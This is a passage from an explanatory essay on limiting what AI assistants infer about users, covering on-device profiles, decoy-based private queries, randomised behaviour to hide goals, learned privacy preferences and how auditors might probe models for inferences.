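Such software, and a profile, would be safer on the user's own phone. Software on the phone could infer that the woman is afraid of her manager and send a larger model only the instruction to leave out any offer to work. The company running the larger model would see the instruction but not the reason, although a long series of such instructions might suggest one. The phone would still contain a detailed model of her, which a partner who knew her passcode could read.

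An assistant can still infer the same things in the next conversation even if it deletes the profile after each one, and ordinary data security doesn't prevent this either. Wei and colleagues point out that companies' security measures mostly keep unauthorised people away from data and do little to restrict what an authorised model infers from it.

Cryptography can let a company's computers process a request that the company cannot read. The model might still form inferences, but nobody at the company could see them. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes these methods as too slow and costly for large language models, and proposes hiding real requests among decoys instead. Each request is divided into a generic part and private details. If someone asks for career suggestions for a person working in cybersecurity, only "cybersecurity" is private. A go-between groups requests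 that share the same generic part, adds decoys about other jobs, and sends the shuffled batch to the company running the model. Encryption prevents the go-between from reading the real job, and the company can't tell which requests are real or who sent them.

Sharing decoys among users cut the cost of queries by a factor of up to 5.6 compared with handling each request separately. The method's answers were over 20% more useful than those of earlier methods that added noise to each request. Even requests with several private details need only a manageable number of decoys. Four details with ten plausible values each allow 10,000 combinations, but by Mai and colleagues' formula, 64 random draws give at least a 95% chance that every value of every detail appears.

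The basic version fails if the go-between and the company share what they know. Mai and colleagues describe an extension that uses several servers to guard against this. Another obstacle is that people may not trust protection they don't understand. Haupt and Hitzig cite a survey in which only 61% of WhatsApp users believed the company's claim that it encrypts their messages end to end.

The method also requires that the user be able to separate private details from the rest of the request. The woman can replace her job title with a decoy, but not her fear, which shows throughout her apologies.

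### Acting so that nobody can tell

People can also hide what they want by changing what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer little from an action that fits several wants equally well. The pantry's owner revealed what he wanted by ordering small bags of crisps. If he ordered small bags of everything, even rice and cat food, his orders would look like those of someone who lives alone or has little space. He would still get small bags of crisps, but he would pay more for his rice.

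When no single action suits every goal, people can act partly at random to make their goal harder to infer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman leaving a station can turn left towards a clinic or right towards a gym, and an app that tracks her location initially gives each destination a 50% probability. If she turns towards the one she wants 90% of the time, a single left turn makes the odds 9 to 1 that it is the clinic. If she lowers the rate to 60%, each turn changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5. After ten trips with six left turns, the odds are 2.25 to 1. But after 100 trips with 60 left turns, they are over 3,000 to 1, and she has walked the wrong way 40 times.

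These figures assume the app uses the correct rate for how often she misleads it. If it still assumes 90%, the first ten trips bring its odds to 81 to 1, so her disguise leaves its conclusion just as correct but makes it overconfident. To hide well, she has to know what the app assumes about her. Kunal Pattanayak and colleagues studied this problem in 2022, using the example of a radar whose target tries to infer its strategy. In their method, the radar deliberately chooses somewhat worse responses to hide its objective.

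An assistant is less able to help a user who hides her goals from it, so it makes more sense for the assistant to hide them from others. In Huang and colleagues' tests, a request for a small fridge could reveal an illness. An assistant that requested a fridge with every hotel booking, without giving a reason, would reveal much less, though some users would pay for fridges they didn't need.

### Learning what someone minds

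A fixed rule about what an assistant may infer will be too strict for some users and too loose for others. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences* that assistants learn each person's privacy preferences. Their proposal uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but at first only the person knows what it is. The person wants the machine to learn from her actions.

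In their version, a reward function R(C, a) scores an action a in a context C. The context contains the five parameters of contextual integrity, such as the type of information and its recipient. The action includes which data the assistant uses and what it does with them. A positive score means that the user would consider the benefit worth the risk to her privacy. After each piece of feedback, f, the assistant updates its beliefs about her scores:

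P(R | history, f) ∝ P(f | R, C) · P(R | history)

If she tells it not to use her location for recommendations, it becomes much less likely that she regards sharing her location as harmless.

The assistant would also learn from implicit feedback, such as a user wording her requests more vaguely after it has used personal information. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more advanced systems could even use physiological signals. Such a system might first measure the woman's anxiety to find out whether she minds having it assessed.

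This starts a regress, because the assistant would also have to infer whether she minds having her wording interpreted, which is itself a privacy preference. Designers can stop the regress by giving the assistant a cautious default that it changes only when she tells it to. Explicit instructions are also often better evidence than wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who mind an inference word their next request vaguely 30% of the time, and people who don't mind do so 20% of the time because vague requests are quicker to type. One vague request then multiplies the odds that she minds by 1.5. If half of those who mind would tell the assistant to stop, and 1% of the others would, an instruction to stop multiplies the odds by 50.

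However, explicit instructions take effort. Zhang and colleagues want to relieve "privacy fatigue", in which people get tired of managing privacy settings and many give up. They also note that people often protect their privacy less than they say they want to. An assistant that gave more weight to what people do than to what they say might therefore conclude that people who click through every notice don't care about privacy. This would be the same mistake the pantry made when it concluded from empty bags that its owner wanted bigger ones.

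### What an auditor can check

The table shows what each design restricts at each stage if it works as intended.

| Design | Forming | Storing | Using | Revealing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal questions | Limits what answers prove, not what they suggest | Less to store | No limit | The outcome may still reveal something |
| Asking instead of inferring | Avoided if the system takes answers at face value | Answers only | Answers only | No limit |
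| Visible profile | No limit | User can delete entries | Limited if replies depend only on the profile | User may be able to restrict access |
| Rewritten requests | Limits the assistant, but the rewriting tool still infers | Less to store | Less to use | Less to reveal |
| Profile on the phone | No limit | Keeps it from the company | No limit | Instructions may hint at it |
| Deletion after use | No limit | Temporary only | Current conversation only | Current conversation only |
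| Decoy requests | Company can't link details to a person | No named record | No limit | Depends on the go-between |
| Learned privacy preferences | Adds inferences about what the user minds | User's preferences apply | User's preferences apply | User's preferences apply |
| Hidden goals | Makes the observer less certain | Less reliable record | Less useful | Less to reveal |

An auditor can inspect the database to see what a system stores, and read its outputs to see what it reveals. Counterfactual tests, which compare the replies to frightened and calm writers, can detect whether it uses an inference. But none of these checks will find an inference that the system forms but doesn't store, reveal or use.

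Pep would be fairly easy to inspect. It has about 10,000 parameters and calculates an explicit probability for each possible preference, so an auditor could list its inferences about a user. A large language model is harder to inspect because it has billions of parameters and no explicit list of inferences. To predict the next word, it converts each piece of text into thousands of numbers and recalculates them through dozens of layers. The numbers that help it continue an apology in the right tone may also encode that the writer is afraid, although no programmer assigned them that role.

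Auditors could use a probe to look for this information. They would collect requests from frightened and calm writers, record the numbers inside the model, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds, the numbers contain information about fear. That doesn't prove the model inferred the fear, because the requests contained the same information and a powerful enough probe might be making the inference itself. If the probe fails, the model may still represent fear in a form that the probe can't detect.

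A stronger test is to change the numbers thought to represent fear and see whether the reply changes. If it does, the model was probably using them. This test can't detect an inference that has no effect on the reply. Training a model until the probe fails doesn't show that the model has stopped representing fear, because it may now represent fear differently.

These difficulties affect a proposal by Wang and colleagues for an "inference-minimizing mode" that people could switch on for sensitive conversations. Wang and colleagues accept that preventing all inference may be difficult, or may make an assistant less useful for mental health support. A user could confirm that the assistant had stopped mentioning her mood, but neither she nor an auditor could easily confirm that the assistant had stopped inferring it.

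It is much easier to check what text a model receives. If the assistant receives only a request for a polite email asking for one day off, it can't infer from the woman's apologies that she is afraid.
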